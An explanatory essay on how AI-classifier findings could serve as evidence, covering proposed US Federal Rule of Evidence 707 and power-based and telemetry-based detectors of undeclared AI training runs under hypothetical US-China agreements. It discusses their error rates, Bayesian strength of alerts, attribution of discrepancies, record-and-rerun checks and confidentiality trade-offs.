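American judges have been considering when a jury may hear software-generated evidence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert witness who relies on AI must show that the method is reliable and suited to the facts of the case. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that when no expert testifies, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from telling the court that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

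A proposed Rule 707 would fill this gap by applying the same reliability requirements to AI output presented without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft after a public consultation that ended in February 2026. The revised draft would ordinarily require the party offering the output to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof of reliability. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice, so that it had a fair chance to respond.

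Some respondents to the consultation wanted an expert in every case, while others thought that unbiased validation tests could be enough or that an expert requirement might become outdated. This disagreement is much like the one over explanation and validation in treaty monitoring. In its draft note, the committee also warns of "function creep", the use of a system for a purpose its designers did not intend. A clear example would be a government presenting a monitoring model's score as proof when engineers built the model to decide which files analysts open first.

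Rule 707 is not in force. The committee recommended no action on it in May 2026, and the law firm Proskauer reports that the body above it sent the draft back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write AI rules.

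Even if the United States adopts the rule, it will govern only whether a court may consider the output. A jury could hear a classifier's result and still acquit. The ICJ has few rules excluding evidence and generally decides how much weight to give it, while a foreign minister at a press conference faces no such rules. A government could still follow the draft voluntarily by notifying the accused state of the finding before announcing it and providing an expert who can answer questions about how the model was tested.

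## Could such findings support a charge under an agreement on AI development?

No arms control treaty yet limits how states train AI models, so a charge under one is hypothetical. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that talks between the United States and China will produce a mix of technical channels and political oversight over at least one to two years, rather than a single treaty. But researchers have already built detectors for AI training, and the detectors' published error rates can be used to estimate how strong an alert would be as evidence.

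*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a specific agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on certain chips. (Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to fit huge amounts of data. Using the finished model, for example to answer customers' questions, is called inference.) A run above the threshold would break the agreement unless the government had declared it and allowed monitoring. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with lists of chips and other monitoring data. If it found a discrepancy, the secretariat could ask for managed access, a form of inspection that protects secrets.

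Daley's agreement is meant to give each side warning of what the other is doing, and it would not slow AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a stricter agreement that would restrict the scale of training.

Suppose that a data centre has declared only inference, and the secretariat's classifier assigns its activity to the category "training".

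### How this differs from nuclear monitoring

The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. Daley cites a comparison by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A large AI cluster is easy to recognise, like a silo, because it is a big building that draws a great deal of power. But like a fermenter, it has more than one use, and its chips may serve customers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. Training is also lawful if the run is small enough or the government has declared it. An undeclared run can be physically identical to a declared one, so no sensor at the data centre could tell them apart.

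A finished training run leaves a model, which the owner can move or copy, and whatever records somebody kept. It leaves no residue like the uranium particles that IAEA inspectors found at Turquzabad. If nobody measured the data centre's power draw during the run, inspectors cannot measure it later.

AI workloads also change quickly. A company can replace the software on its chips within days, whereas rock transmits seismic waves in much the same way for centuries. A false-positive rate measured on AI workloads in spring may therefore be wrong by autumn. To show that the rate was still very low, monitors would have to collect thousands of new compliant cases whenever ordinary workloads changed substantially.

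An agreement on AI training would start with no record of past violations from which to estimate a base rate. Nuclear safeguards, by comparison, have at least six confirmed cases over several decades.

Monitors could measure a detector's sensitivity to an ordinary, undisguised training run much better than seismologists can measure a classifier's sensitivity to a first nuclear test. Nobody can stage nuclear tests to try out a classifier, but training runs are legal and common, so monitors could test a detector on as many as they could afford. Each declared run would supply another example.

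### What the detectors have achieved

Training and inference use a chip differently, which affects its power draw. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that power measurements from one Nvidia H200 chip separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The classifier was tested on AI models absent from its training data. However, an overall accuracy figure combines misses and false alarms, so it does not show how strong an alert is as evidence.

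In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that chips already produce once a second, such as temperature, memory use and power. Their classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training runs and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of other runs as training. About 97 per cent of the runs it labelled as training were correctly labelled, but this figure depends on how common training was in the data (867 of 1,404 runs). With the same error rates, if only one run in a thousand were training, about 3 per cent of those labels would be correct.

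Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for secret training would probably accept more false positives to miss fewer runs, while a cloud company would not want to flag its customers' legitimate work. The regulator's alerts would then be weaker evidence for a charge.

The classifier was also less accurate on unfamiliar equipment, as seismic networks are with unfamiliar rock. Versions trained on a single consumer graphics card often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips, but one trained on eight chip models scored above 99 per cent on the ninth.

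Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a model that learned what declared work looks like from the electric current supplied to one chip, then flagged any five-second stretch that looked different. The model needed no examples of training workloads. To reduce false alarms, the monitor raised an alarm only after flagging three of five consecutive stretches.

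All these methods need access to individual chips or their power cables. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a method that needs only a power meter for the whole facility. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute at high power, then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. The method divides five minutes of meter readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly power varies at each frequency. It then searches for a strong rhythm that persists from frame to frame, deducting points if the rhythm jumps to a different frequency. In one example, ordinary inference scored 0.73, below the alert threshold of about 0.91.

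| Study | What the detector measures | Training detected | False positives | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the chip | 98.9% | 3.06% | Nine chip models |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second stretches | 0.6% when generating text, 0.1% when idle | One chip, 23.4 hours of recordings |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole facility | At least 96% of five-minute periods, if undisguised | 1%, set in advance | Simulated data centres |

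A low false-alarm rate for single chips can still produce many false alarms across a large cluster. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is also too few to establish a rate, and the true rate could be five times higher or forty times lower. It would be better to look for many chips raising alarms together, as would happen in a large training run.

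A harmless change could also affect every chip at once. Kimpson found that if the reference recordings omitted one permitted activity, reading users' prompts, the model flagged all of it. If they omitted idle time as well, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of idle time. An inspector could cause this by forgetting to record something the operator had properly declared. As with the crane at the fuel pond, the alarm means only that the activity differs from the reference recordings.

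Another set-up mistake disabled the monitor without any visible sign. The model had learned one kind of declared work, but its alarm threshold was set using recordings of two kinds. The monitor missed all 188 test episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on ordinary work. Testing it on known training exposed the fault, because it flagged only 0.17 per cent of that training, while the working monitor flagged all of it. An all-clear should therefore come with the result of a recent test of this kind.

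### One alarm among 200 data centres

The facility meter is the easiest of these detectors to imagine in an agreement between rivals, because it can sit outside the operator's control. Suppose the secretariat monitors 200 data centres and one is secretly training a model. With 96 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, the meters would produce about 276 correct alerts a day at that site and 573 false ones across the other 199. Only about a third of the alerts would be correct, but the training site would stand out because its meter would produce an alert in nearly every five-minute interval.

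Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that combines a whole day's readings. It raised a false alarm on 3 of 2,000 simulated days of compliant work, or 0.15 per cent. If it catches every undisguised run, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 667. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities of training:

| Share of data centres secretly training | After one five-minute alert | After one day-long alarm |
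|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 83% | 97% |
| 1 in 200 | 33% | 77% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 25% |

There is no history of violations to show which row is right, so a suspicious government could choose the first and claim to be 97 per cent certain, while its rival could defend the last. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Three false alarms in 2,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.05 and 0.44 per cent, and that range alone means the middle row's 77 per cent could be anywhere from 53 to 91 per cent.

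The statistical method partly remedies the problem of false alarms, because it is designed to keep the chance of one at about 0.1 per cent for a single uninterrupted watch, however long it lasts. If the secretariat restarted the test every day, the 199 compliant sites would still cause about 110 false alarms a year. Monthly restarts would cut the total to two or three. The drawback is that alarms would come later, because a long quiet period counts against a later alarm.

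These calculations assume that real data centres behave like the simulated ones. Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of inference power and had no measurements from a real facility to check it against. They also note that the method detects a repeating schedule, which does not have to come from training. Processing large batches of documents with a finished model can produce a similar pattern, and so can a chip's own power controls.

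Suppose that four of the 199 compliant data centres do such batch work all day. They would trigger the alarm as reliably as the violator, so only about one alarm in five would be right. They would trigger it again the next day, so repeated alarms would not help. The secretariat could discover this by visiting the sites and learning what their normal work looks like. But if false alarms depend on the site, even a trial at all 200 data centres without any false alarm would support only the claim that the false-alarm rate is below 1.5 per cent.

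Even if the alarm correctly indicates training, the run may have been too small to need declaring. The agreement limits how much computation a run uses, which the meter method does not measure, so a charge would need other evidence of that amount.

### Tolerating misses and tolerating false hits

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss errors in a classifier with a different task, which would read users' queries to a deployed model and the model's answers, then report only "permitted" or "not permitted". Scher and Thiergart suggest that it could miss many violations and still be useful, because a state would need many forbidden queries to achieve much, and finding even one would reveal a serious breach.

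A classifier that misses most forbidden queries can still flag at least one if a state makes many of them. If it catches only 1 per cent of forbidden queries and a state makes 500, the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99 per cent.

False positives accumulate in the same way. Suppose an excellent classifier wrongly marks only one permitted query in a million, and a compliant company handles a billion queries a day. The company would get about 1,000 false hits daily. Both the cheating state and the compliant company would have at least one hit almost every day, so the existence of a hit would have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and would be almost no evidence of cheating.

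Scher and Thiergart consider a further check, for example by human inspectors, critical. In this example the inspectors would supply nearly all the evidence. If they wrongly confirmed 1 false hit in 1,000, the company would face about one falsely confirmed violation a day. The software's false positives are therefore tolerable only if the people checking them almost never confirm one. The inspectors would also read 1,000 innocent users' queries a day, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that checking hits without leaking sensitive information may be difficult.

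Their tolerance for misses also makes sense for training runs, which can last for weeks and give a detector thousands of chances to catch one. The human check is harder to transfer. An inspector can read a query and see that it asks for help with a cyberattack, but cannot tell from a power trace whether a model was learning or processing documents. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people are much better at rejecting a machine's mistakes when they can see the answer for themselves.

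### Asking for an explanation

The secretariat would next ask the operator privately what the data centre was doing. The answer may settle little because of what *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a monitoring system, calls the "attribution problem": a mismatch in the data could come from cheating, a software fault or a stray particle that flips a bit in a chip. False positives will destroy the agreement if the monitors treat every fault as cheating, but a cheater can always claim a malfunction if they accept that answer every time.

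The draft proposes that the parties study typical false alarms before the system enters service. They would also agree on a series of steps that reveal progressively more information and end by attributing the problem to error or intent. How to design those steps is one of the draft's open questions for readers. Some problems may never be attributed to either, as the dispute over the 2020 signal from Lop Nur shows.

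Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and how to respond to one, with measures such as extra inspections coming before harsher ones. The challenge process would have to be fast, because if the secretariat establishes a violation only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the other government has lost the warning the agreement was supposed to provide. But a fast process is risky for a compliant operator, because finding an innocent explanation takes time.

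Daley does not settle who would judge ambiguous evidence. Panda and McKeon (2026) note in *Trust, but P(verify)* that in arms control the parties themselves decide whether the behaviour they observe complies with the agreement. If there were only two parties, the accuser and the accused would be the judges. The joint commission of the 1987 missile treaty had the same structure and could not resolve the dispute over Russia's missile. A jointly governed secretariat could also deadlock unless its technical staff could publish findings without both governments' consent.

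Panda and McKeon also warn against worst-case thinking, which is tempting when a government fears that its rival will develop a powerful new AI first. In the table above, such a government would start from 1 in 20 or higher. Panda and McKeon think politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification, and they expect the same for AI.

Treaty drafters could narrow these arguments by writing obligations that an operator can prove it has met. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how countries could turn general goals into concrete claims that others can check. "This data centre ran only these three models in March" is such a claim, whereas "we have no secret training programme" is almost impossible to prove. They add that finding practical arrangements that the US and China can both accept will take more research and testing.

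### Proof from records and reruns

Allegations could be easier to check under an AI agreement than under older treaties. Nuclear inspectors cannot rerun last year's reprocessing campaign, but a computer can keep a detailed record of the computations it runs, and someone else can repeat many of them later.

The system in the working draft would collect such records with devices attached to the data centre's network cables. The devices would turn the traffic into hashes, the short strings also used to seal a monitoring model, and give only these to the other country. The operator would keep the original data. Later, the monitors would choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to load the corresponding data onto computers in a secure room with no outside connection. Those computers would check that the data fit the hashes, repeat the recorded work and release only an answer that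 both sides had agreed to disclose.

If the accused data centre really spent the week on inference, its records should contain the users' requests, and rerunning those requests on the declared model should give answers that match the recorded ones. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar check for a declared training run, in which inspectors rerun short segments of the training between saved copies of the model. If an operator had invented 1 per cent of the records, 300 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one invented record. Inspectors use the same kind of random sampling to look for empty containers in a plutonium store.

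An invented record is harder to spot than an empty container, though. Rounding can make reruns differ slightly even when no one has cheated, so the monitors must decide how large a difference to accept, which makes false alarms possible again.

The monitors could also add up the chips' time. A cluster of 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If a run above the threshold takes at least 3 million chip-hours, an operator who can account for more than 11.4 million, or 79 per cent, has shown that this cluster did not complete such a run that month. An honest operator's account may also fall short of the total. Scher and Thiergart explain that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations might have used 1.5 × 10^25. A third of the chips' operations would then appear to be missing.

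Even with these limits, records and reruns would give an accuser much better evidence than the classifier. If the operator's data do not match its own hashes, or large amounts of chip time remain unexplained after every innocent cause has been checked, the accuser can say that the declaration was false. That charge would resemble the one against North Korea in 1993, which rested on specific contradictions in the country's own account. The classifier's alert would serve only as the reason to examine that week's records.

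Researchers in several countries are hopeful about this approach. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that even under pessimistic assumptions, many agreements could be verifiable without speculative technology, although some would need major investment. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model or its data. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends audit trails that are hard to falsify and says that companies' own reports cannot replace outside verification. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), hardware protections could give more confidence that a report came from the monitored chips.

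Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the verification mechanisms they surveyed needed years of development, and they called a computing centre that both sides trust "a tall order". Records from known chips also do not cover clusters that a government has not declared. Governments could make progress before any dispute by testing verification systems together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1988 experiment. Daley similarly recommends joint tests of what a system detects and what information it leaks, with independent replication and published estimates of uncertainty.

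### The secrets an innocent operator would have to reveal

An operator can answer a question about a crane with a work order, but to answer an alert about training, it may have to show what thousands of chips were computing. That could include a company's most valuable code or a military project. Scher and Thiergart write that in some futures this material would be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

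Daley explains that even seemingly harmless data, such as records of chip use, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, where its bottlenecks are and how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. A rival could store the data and analyse them years later with better AI. A government that fears this shares less, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and prompts the other side to demand more access. Improved analysis can worsen the problem because it extracts more secrets from the same records.

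An operator's refusal to open its records would be weak evidence of noncompliance at a site with military work, as it would be at a secret missile base. However, the agreement could make it a breach to reject every form of managed access.

Supporters of cryptographic methods reply that these methods remove much of this conflict. The American site Lawfare explains that one country could run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result was correct, while the other saw only the result. This would be a clear improvement on letting foreign inspectors see secret material. Daley accepts that such a proof can limit what its own output reveals, but points out that intelligence agencies will combine the output with other sources. He wants the inspected state to be able to check what the monitors collected and kept, but thinks no one has shown that any system could guarantee this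 against a hostile government.

### A rule that cameras could check

Scher and Thiergart also describe a rule that would require no access to code and depend much less on classifiers. Operators would arrange their chips in groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Ordinary chatbots would still work, because questions and answers contain little data. But in a common form of large-scale training, the groups would have to repeatedly exchange updates to all of the model's numbers.

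For a model with 405 billion 16-bit parameters, a single exchange would take about 16 seconds over a typical fast connection of 400 gigabits per second, and 75 days at the suggested limit of 1 megabit per second. Compression could shorten this considerably, but training would still be very slow.

Inspectors and cameras could check the cables and switches. An illegal fast connection would be visible in a photograph, much as the Krasnoyarsk radar was. The agreement could ban the connection itself, so an accuser would not have to prove how anyone had used it.

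The rule could prevent permitted work with images and video, and a government that decided to leave the agreement could quickly reconnect its chips. Developers are also finding ways to train models over slower connections, so the parties would have to revise the limits regularly. Otherwise, an operator could obey the rule and still complete a large training run.
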